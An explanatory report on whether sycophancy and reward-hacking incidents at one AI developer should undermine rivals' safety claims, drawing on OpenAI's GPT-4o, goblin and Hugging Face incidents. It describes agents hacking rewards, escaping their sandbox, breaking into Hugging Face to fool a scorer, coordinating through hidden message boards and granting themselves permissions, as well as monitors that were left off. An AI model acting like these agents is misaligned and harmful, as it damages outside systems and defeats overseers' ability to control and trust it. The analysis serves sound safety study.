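# Whether one developer's sycophancy or reward-hacking incident should warn all developers

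## What are sycophancy, reward hacking and a standing safety claim?

Companies that build large AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually assemble an argument that a model is safe enough before they release it. Sometimes one of these companies finds that its model has been flattering users or cheating on tasks, and publishes what happened. A rival company then has to decide whether the safety argument it already accepted for its own model still holds, and whether finding out is worth the staff time or a delayed release. It Faces this decision even though its model has not changed and nobody has seen it behave this way. The decision depends partly on how models come to flatter and cheat, and partly on what the safety argument claimed.

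### Flattery and cheating

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user in ways that make its answers less accurate or its advice worse. For example, a user excitedly shares a plan to put their savings into a candle shop, and the chatbot praises the idea without mentioning that the sales figures don't add up. Researchers often define sycophancy more narrowly, as giving answers that match the user's beliefs rather than true ones. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits this definition to Sharma and colleagues. The wider definition also covers advice, where there is often no single fact to get wrong. In the best-known case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, cites this case.

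Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. For example, suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that converts dates from one format to another, and an automatic test checks it on five dates. The model writes code that returns the right answer for those five and nonsense for all others. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that AI agents often do this and sometimes attack the test itself.

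An over-friendly adviser and a dishonest programmer don't look like the same problem. What connects them is that developers cannot measure what they want directly. They measure a stand-in, or proxy: user ratings for helpful conversation, passing tests for working code. Training then adjusts the model towards whatever the proxy scores highly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write this as a gap between two quantities. For a request x and an answer y, let r\*(x, y) be how good the answer really is by the developer's lights, and r̃(x, y) the score it receives. The proxy gap is

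Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y).

Suppose a candid reply about the candle shop is worth 8 out of 10 to the user but gets a rating of 5, while a gushing reply is worth 3 and gets a 7. Training favors higher-rated replies, so the gushing reply becomes more likely. With the date converter, an honest function and the five-date fake both pass the test, so they get the same score, and the fake may be easier to find. High scores tend to go with good answers early in training, but this link weakens as further training pushes the model toward kinds of answers that the scoring method handles badly. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

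Wang and colleagues therefore class sycophancy as a form of reward hacking. In their scheme, sycophancy exploits agreement, a surface feature of answers that correlates with high scores, while rewriting a test tampers with the scoring process itself. The separate names are still useful because an evaluation that catches a model endorsing a false belief will not catch it editing a file.

A single name can cover several faults. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the models' text identified the mode correctly just 57.8% of the time, but the modes were perfectly separable inside the model from the fourteenth layer onward. Two developers could therefore both report "sycophancy", with nearly identical transcripts, and need to fix different faults.

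### How developers train a model, and what they share

Training pipelines have converged on a sequence of stages that *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) calls a "quasi-standard". Pre-training comes first, followed by several stages of post-training. The datasets used at each stage, known as the developer's "recipe", differ between developers.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, from an enormous body of text. Developers share this objective, and their text overlaps because much of it comes from the public web. Occasionally, one developer builds on another's pre-trained model. For example, Tülu 3, an openly documented model, starts from a base model that Meta trained. But each developer chooses how to filter and weight the text, and some add a further round of training on a smaller, higher-quality mix.

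The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers from curated pairs of requests and responses. The technique is widely used, but each developer decides what counts as a good response. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does so in a constitution. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes that developers who sign the European Union's code for general-purpose AI commit to supplying a document of this kind. Character training, which aims to give a model stable traits such as warmth or candour, can use example answers as well as later rewards. A developer that wants warmth has to decide how often its example answers should disagree with the user.

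Preference learning replaces the single good answer with a comparison. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the main model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(new model ‖ starting model).

Here E[r(x, y)] is the average score from the reward model, D measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. When β is small, the model can drift far to get a high score. Some developers skip the separate reward model and learn from the comparisons directly. Others replace human raters with an AI judge, but Wang and colleagues note that the model then inherits the judge's blind spots. Developers share this math and probably also a weakness in their human raters, who may systematically prefer answers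 that affirm their own views.

Each developer has its own reward mix, meaning the signals it rewards and the weight it gives to each, and its own raters and rating instructions. A harmless example of what one developer's rewards can do is ChatGPT's habit, in 2026, of bringing up goblins and gremlins. Rogero recounts OpenAI's explanation that a reward built to encourage a "Nerdy" persona gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then trained new models on some of those answers, and the habit spread.

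The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts mathematics or programming problems, and a program checks the result. Even an objective checker can be fooled, because it typically checks only the outcome, so a guess or a faked solution can receive as much reward as honest work. The method is widespread, but developers differ in the tasks they set, how well they seal the tests off from the model, and how carefully they look for cheating. 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 call for AI agents to find and repair flawed training tasks before models can exploit them.

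Monitoring means checking a model's reasoning, actions or outputs during training, testing or use. It continues after release, and each developer sets up its own monitoring.

### Safety cases and the claims that outlast them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safe enough system as one that poses no unacceptable risk. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and has since spread to cars and healthcare.

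The argument usually has a top-level claim, which its writers break into smaller claims until each rests on some evidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three arguments a developer can make: that the model cannot cause the harm (inability), that it could but safeguards would stop it (control), and that it could but will not (trustworthiness). Inability arguments are little help with flattery or test-tampering, since any capable model can write a compliment or edit a file, so a developer has to rely on its own safeguards and the model's dispositions.

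Safety arguments based on either alignment or control are not yet secure. Sam Bowman worked on Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), he said he was fairly convinced that current models have no hidden malign intentions, but that Anthropic could not rule out rare failures in which something in the context makes a model depart from its usual persona. He also said that no frontier developer yet had all the infrastructure needed for a compelling argument based on control. Anthropic called its document a "risk report" because "safety case" suggests a rigour that other industries get from decades of failure statistics. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* likewise treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

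A standing safety claim is one that a developer accepted earlier and still relies on, for instance that a model rarely endorses a user's false beliefs about medicine. Such a claim can become outdated without anyone noticing. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers tend to write safety cases to justify a release, whereas other safety-critical industries keep them as working documents from first design to decommissioning. If a developer stops using its safety case after release, nobody is responsible for checking whether another developer's incident affects it.

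OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly answers this complaint. It commits the company to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". Its risk assessments may also draw on outside research and on other deployed models. However, the framework concerns severe harm, such as help with cyberattacks or a loss of control over a model, and its risk categories do not include everyday flattery.

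A defeater is new information that gives a reason to doubt a claim or the evidence for it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by their target. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the claim is false, an undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, and an undercutting defeater casts doubt on the step from evidence to conclusion. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an influential account of how to write assurance cases, requires a search for defeaters because people building a case for a system tend to read the evidence in its favour. OpenAI's training guidelines apply the same idea. Reportedly, a colleague must write a dissenting report on each safety case, and a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, triggers a plan to pause the affected training runs.

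A defeater is a reason to re-examine a claim, which may still hold. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) leaves several defeaters open in its worked example and treats them as places that need more evidence or argument. Many of the example's defeaters would have defeated an argument based on inability alone, but they do less damage there because the case also relies heavily on control. Small doubts add up quickly when every part of a case has to hold at once. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven components and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each.

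### What a rival's incident can weaken

A developer who says "Our model is safe from this" is usually making three claims. The behaviour claim is that the model does not act this way. The testing claim is that if it did, the developer's tests would have shown it. This depends on test sensitivity, the probability that a test detects a fault that is present. The monitoring claim is that if the tests missed the fault, monitoring would catch it in time to prevent serious harm.

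Suppose a rival reports that its coding model edits test files, but only on long tasks and only after it gets stuck. A developer with a similar training method has some reason to doubt its behaviour claim. If the developer's tests use short tasks, it has more reason to doubt its testing claim, even if its model doesn't have the fault, because those tests could never have triggered it. If its monitor reads only the finished code, not the commands that produced it, the monitoring claim fails. The example is plausible. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes did so on harder variants.

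The behaviour claim depends on the testing claim. A developer believes that its model does not cheat largely because the tests came back clean, but a clean result is very weak evidence if the test could not have found the fault. An incident can therefore matter to a developer whose training is nothing like the rival's. If both companies relied on the same public benchmark and it missed the problem at one of them, the other has reason to trust its own clean result less. Its model counts as unaffected only because nobody has observed the failure in it, and it may have the same problem.

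Monitoring depends on people as well as software. For the Claude report, Bowman's team spent months working through scenarios, asking who would see a given behaviour, whom they would tell and how fast anyone would respond. Sycophancy can be harder to catch than reward hacking, because a user who receives undeserved praise may well click the thumbs-up button, whereas an edited test file leaves a trace.

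### The two positions

One side argues that one developer's failure should warn the others because all of them train capable models against imperfect scores, which Wang and colleagues describe as a shared "structural vulnerability". In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested models of different sizes on simple text-based tasks with a visible reward and a hidden safety goal. The models pursued the visible reward at the expense of the hidden goal without any training on those tasks, and further reinforcement learning widened the gap. On this view, a failure at one company is evidence about all of them, because every company runs the same process. A rival that has found no such failure may not have looked in the right place, so its standing safety claims should lose some credence (the probability a reasonable person gives them on the evidence) as soon as the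 failure is reported.

The opposing argument is that a common sequence of training stages leaves most decisions to each developer, and those decisions shape how a model behaves. Yang and colleagues argue that human preferences, which every developer's raters supply, may be less responsible for sycophancy than developers' own choices of training data. In Thaman's benchmark, reward hacking was "widespread but heterogeneous", with different models cheating in qualitatively different ways. On this view, an incident is mainly evidence about the rewards, data and checks that produced it. A developer that made different choices and tests for the same behaviour has learned little about its own model, and can reasonably leave its safety claims standing until someone shows that the same cause is at work there.

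## What caused the best-documented incidents?

Which side is right depends partly on what caused the failures. OpenAI has published detailed diagnoses of three incidents: the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the goblin habit it explained a year later, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Few other cases reveal as much about what went wrong in training, testing and monitoring, but three cases from one company can't show how common each cause is across the industry or whether OpenAI's models fail more often than others.

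### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Users immediately complained that it flattered them absurdly. For example, it saw promise in one person's joke proposal to open a café serving soggy cereal, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) recount in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model.

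OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small adjustments separately, then combining the promising ones into a single model. This time the adjustments included fresher data, changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new reward was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

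OpenAI did not give the weights, but invented numbers can show how this works. Suppose training combines two signals into one score,

R = (1 − w) · P + w · T,

where P is the primary reward, T is the thumbs reward, and w is the share of the score that depends on T. A candid answer gets P = 0.8 and T = 0.5, while a flattering one gets P = 0.5 and T = 0.9. At w = 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.58. At w = 0.35 it still wins, narrowly. At w = 0.5 the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65, and training starts pushing the model towards flattery. Two changes that each add 0.15 to w would look harmless if engineers tested them one at a time, and would tip the balance once combined. That fits OpenAI's observation that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

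User memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it increased sycophancy broadly.

OpenAI's checks before release gave conflicting results. The model generally did well on offline tests, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and the group seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back to it daily. The expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model, were less happy, and some said it felt slightly off. No test at this stage measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it.

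OpenAI released the update because trial users liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call". The trial was weak evidence about sycophancy because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, and the trial mostly measured that same proxy again. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on a score.

It's less clear how much the testers had warned the company. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. The employees' account makes it seem more likely that OpenAI overruled an objection rather than overlooked the problem.

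The diagnosis also doesn't explain why GPT-4o flattered people in the first place. The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too, and chief executive Sam Altman had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. If the April update introduced the thumbs reward, as OpenAI says, that reward can't explain the flattery in March, though it probably explains why the problem suddenly got worse. A rival that has never trained on thumbs data can rule out that reward as a cause of sycophancy in its own model, but it can't rule out whatever caused the earlier flattery.

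### The goblins

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblin habit to a particular reward, though it is a stretch to call the habit reward hacking. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers than before. The company did not find this especially alarming. Goblin mentions became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that most of them came from answers to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT then offered. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT.

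The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explains some of this. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI compared the model's answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with creatures higher. OpenAI had meant to reward a playful style, not goblins in particular, but a goblin metaphor turned out to be an easy way to earn the reward.

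That still didn't explain why the model mentioned goblins to users who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, so the habit had spread beyond the rewarded setting. Reusing the model's own answers in supervised fine-tuning then created a feedback loop. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further searching found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

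OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did. So OpenAI used the instructions for its coding assistant, Codex, to tell the model not to mention them. OpenAI published its explanation the same week outsiders noticed those instructions, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

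The evidence here is better than for GPT-4o, because OpenAI compared answers to the same task and could see which reward gave higher scores to those that mentioned goblins. It is still not conclusive, because OpenAI did not report the cleanest test, which would be to retrain the model without the Nerdy reward and count how often it mentions goblins. Another developer is very unlikely to have this exact reward, but it may well have others that apply only in one mode of its product. This incident is a reason to check whether the effects of those rewards stay in that mode.

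### The Hugging Face incident

During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into outside systems, including some belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the AI agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and published its diagnosis on 26 August, the same day that staff of two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation.

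The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each give an agent a piece of software with a specified flaw and ask it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to reject flags obtained this way, and that they went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In July, Fortune (2026) had given a different motive, reporting that the models broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the peak, about 60% were mainly trying to learn how to fool the scorer, and about 30% were mainly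 looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These figures are rough, because an AI model classified the motives and the investigators had little time to check its work.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include the expected check, so an agent could have submitted a flag it obtained by cheating and received full marks. The difference in motive matters because a developer that responded only by hiding its answer keys would not address the main motive.

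#### Cheating that training rewarded

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the cheating partly to reinforcement learning. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. In its reasoning, the agent briefly questioned whether this was allowed, then moved on. In another task, described in the accompanying technical report, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but its tools could not set one. The agent gave itself extra permissions on the machine, changed the time and was rewarded for that too.

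OpenAI searched its training records and found that this sort of behaviour had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. This would be expected if the rewards were reinforcing the behaviour, but it could also mean that the model was becoming more capable and finding cheats it would previously have missed. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what happened in July.

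The training environment also had gaps. From May, agents in training found ways to leave notes for one another in a shared system that stored software packages, and some gained internet access that OpenAI had not meant them to have. The research model trained during this period, and by July it had already practiced getting around restrictions.

#### Tasks with no safe way to stop

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. That is more than 22%, so either the estimate is too high or models had sometimes produced correct answers for impossible tasks in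 another way.

A person given an impossible assignment would normally say so, but these agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had also allowed some of them far more reasoning than its customers can buy, to measure the most the models could do, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. Developers train models to persist because hard work requires it, but persistence becomes a problem when training doesn't favor admitting that a task is impossible over cheating. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

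Impossible tasks had caused trouble before July. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying for a long time and attacked part of OpenAI's infrastructure to try to reach the files. Four days later, another agent that couldn't get a file it needed left the first message, a note asking others for the file.

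#### Agents that followed one another

OpenAI trains its models to work in teams and communicate through an official tool. The agents in the ExploitGym tests were supposed to work alone. In its training records, OpenAI found rare cases in which agents without the tool communicated through shared storage, and training had rewarded this as well. The company believes the habit came from the team training.

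About 1,200 agents took part in the message board, and roughly 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, and sometimes that they were unethical, but rarely stopped. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. A few declined, but none tried to alert a human, and the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering it.

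#### Monitors that were not running

OpenAI had systems that read a model's written reasoning and flag worrying plans. It used them on many of its training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. When OpenAI later ran its current system on the records, it found that this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That result benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring since July, partly based on what it learned from the incident.

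Monitoring failed in two ways. The best monitors were off, and when other people and tools noticed something, no one stopped the tests in response. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, the company repaired the affected system and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders who handled the outage did not understand what the message board meant.

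#### The production set-up

Customers use OpenAI's models with a system prompt that tells the model to stay within bounds, software that controls its access to tools, and in some cases a second model that reviews risky actions. The ExploitGym runs had much less of this protection. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks infrastructure it is not supposed to touch. OpenAI found that the rate "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the system prompt and surrounding software from OpenAI's products.

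This is the strongest evidence in the three cases that a developer's choices outside training can change the outcome. But the result is preliminary, and OpenAI didn't say how much of the drop came from the prompt rather than the software. "Can drop" may also describe the best case. At this scale, even a hundredfold drop can leave a problem. If 1,000 of 10,000 agents attacked something in the bare set-up, ten would still do so in the protected one. In July, one agent's message started the board that hundreds of others joined.

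### How far to trust a developer's own account

Almost everything known about how training caused these incidents comes from OpenAI, and the investigators, METR and Redwood, could not check it. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour and reasoning, none of which covered how that behaviour arose in training. OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of May. The investigators spent six days on site, had no access to the research model, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators said they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation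 more frightening than its findings.

The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did and what they wrote while doing it, but it offers no independent support for any explanation of why training produced agents like that. To provide that support, The Decoder reports, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar behaviour and ideally to run ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. OpenAI did the searching itself and reported no ablation tests for any of the three incidents, so the causes it proposed remain well-informed hypotheses.

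A developer can also mislead by leaving things out. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The later timeline puts the decisive alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems and three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The first statement was accurate, but it made OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was. Forlini also points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt it gave the agents. The outside investigators reported that the instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw, which makes it hard to blame the cheating on an unclear request.

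Developers also revise their first diagnoses. In the first days after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's fuller account later that week added the weakened primary reward, the combination of changes and the missing test. OpenAI at first saw the Hugging Face incident mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. A rival that decides in the first week whether its own safety claims still hold may be relying on a wrong diagnosis.

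OpenAI's admissions that it overruled its testers, left its monitors off and missed warnings in May and June are fairly credible, because it had little to gain from making them. Its claim that reward hacking occurs in all current frontier models needs more outside evidence because it spreads the blame, and so does the hundredfold drop it reported, because that reassures paying customers. Either could be true, and Thaman's benchmark results, which show widespread reward hacking, support the first. Naming a very specific cause can also be convenient, because a company can remove one bad reward and declare the problem fixed. The restored version of GPT-4o also flattered users, which is a reason not to accept such a declaration too quickly.

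### Which causes could other developers share?

In the table below, "common practice" means the cause comes from a method most large developers use. "OpenAI's own choice" includes its mistakes. "Unknown" means the published evidence doesn't show how far other developers share the cause, or whether it was a cause at all.

| Incident | Cause | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Learning from human approval, which can favour agreeable answers | Common practice | Preference learning is a standard stage of training |
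| GPT-4o | A new thumbs reward, combined with other changes that weakened the primary reward | OpenAI's own choice | OpenAI chose the signals and their weights |
| GPT-4o | Memory of past conversations | Unknown | OpenAI saw it worsen some cases but found no broad effect |
| GPT-4o | No sycophancy test before launch, and release despite testers' doubts | OpenAI's own choice | Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
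| Goblins | A personality reward that favoured creature words | OpenAI's own choice | The reward served one feature of ChatGPT |
| Goblins | A rewarded habit spreading to other settings | Common practice | Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a habit stays where a developer rewards it |
| Goblins | Reusing the model's answers as training examples without catching the habit | Unknown | OpenAI's account doesn't cover how other developers filter such examples |
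| Hugging Face | Rewards for results, whether or not the model cheated | Common practice | Automatic checkers typically look only at the outcome |
| Hugging Face | Gaps in the training environment that let agents practise getting around restrictions | OpenAI's own choice | OpenAI built and ran the environment |
| Hugging Face | Impossible tasks, with too little reward for stopping | Unknown | Others can run the same test, but how they reward stopping is unclear |
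| Hugging Face | Unauthorised communication between agents | Unknown | OpenAI suspects its team training, but Wijk and colleagues mention similar message boards at other companies |
| Hugging Face | Very large reasoning budgets, monitors left off and warnings missed | OpenAI's own choice | OpenAI set the budgets and the monitoring, and its staff handled the warnings |

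## Do these failures come from training methods that developers share?

Three of the causes in that table are common practice: learning from human approval, rewarding results however the model got them, and rewarded habits that spread to other settings. If these practices made OpenAI's models flatter and cheat, other developers have reason to worry about theirs. The argument goes like this:

1. Developers train their models with similar methods.
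2. Those methods produce sycophancy and reward hacking.
3. So a failure in one developer's model is evidence that other developers' models have it too.

One developer's incident should warn the others only if they share what caused it. Suppose every developer uses preference learning, but it makes a model flatter people only when the raters get careless instructions. A developer that gives careful instructions would then learn little from a careless rival's incident, even though both use the same method.

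How much a developer should learn from another's incident also depends on what it already believed. A developer that was sure its methods cause reward hacking should have doubted its own model before any rival reported a problem. The developers that learn most are those that were unsure what causes the failure or thought their own model was an exception.

### What developers have in common

Few people dispute that most developers put their models through the same sequence of training stages. Developers also use each other's models to produce training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the preference data behind OLMo 3, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. For about half of the examples, the preferred answer came from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and the rejected answer from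 a much smaller Qwen model. For most of the rest, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 open models. Yang and colleagues report that frontier models also wrote a sizeable share of the example answers that three open model families learned to imitate.

The largest companies don't release their datasets or reward mixes, so outsiders can't check how similar these are. There is good evidence that developers use similar training stages, patchy evidence that they use similar data, and very little evidence that they use similar rewards. OpenAI found much of its trouble in the rewards.

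### The case against human approval

The argument that these failures come from shared training methods predates all three OpenAI incidents. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They dropped correct answers when the user questioned them, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. They also repeated users' mistakes about who had written a famous poem.

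The researchers thought this consistency pointed to how companies train these models "rather than an idiosyncratic detail of a particular system". But the size of the effect varied. When a user suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27%, while GPT-4's fell the least.

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for the cause in that feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data, used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had preferred. Agreeing with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed the chance of an answer winning by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also helped. Human raters and the reward models trained on their choices usually preferred a true answer to a well-written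 flattering one, but not always. Optimising answers harder against Claude 2's reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a later analysis of three preference datasets, weakens this explanation a little. The preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and ties were common. People often favoured agreement most strongly when it was appropriate, for instance because the user was right.

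More seriously, the 2023 comparison included no assistant trained without human feedback. All five assistants had also gone through pre-training and probably supervised fine-tuning, so any of these stages could explain their shared sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) likewise describes the wider evidence that preference learning amplifies sycophancy as mostly observational. Identifying the stage responsible requires testing the same model after each one.

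### Testing the same model after every stage

Yang and colleagues did this in November 2026. They needed developers that publish a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after every stage of training, along with the training recipe. They found three suitable families: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They ran each checkpoint through three tests:

- SycEval asks mathematical and medical questions, then pushes back on the answer with increasingly elaborate rebuttals. The score in the table below is the rate at which a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
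- The Perez test has a user describe their background and beliefs, then ask which of two opinions the model supports. A score of 50% would be neutral.
- ELEPHANT uses requests for personal advice and counts answers that validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise.

The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers at each stage. A "base model" has had pre-training but no post-training.

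| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference learning | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
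| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the model's score before preference learning was at least 92% of its score afterward. Preference learning raised the score in only four comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and three of those four involved OLMo 3. The largest rise after supervised fine-tuning was 11.7 points, when OLMo 3 went through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a stage in which human approval plays no direct part.

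The three tests give different results for where sycophancy starts, though. It jumps during supervised fine-tuning on personal advice, but on factual questions the base models are the most sycophantic and fine-tuning reduces it. Base models also produce a lot of garbled text, which the researchers filtered out, so their scores are less reliable than the others.

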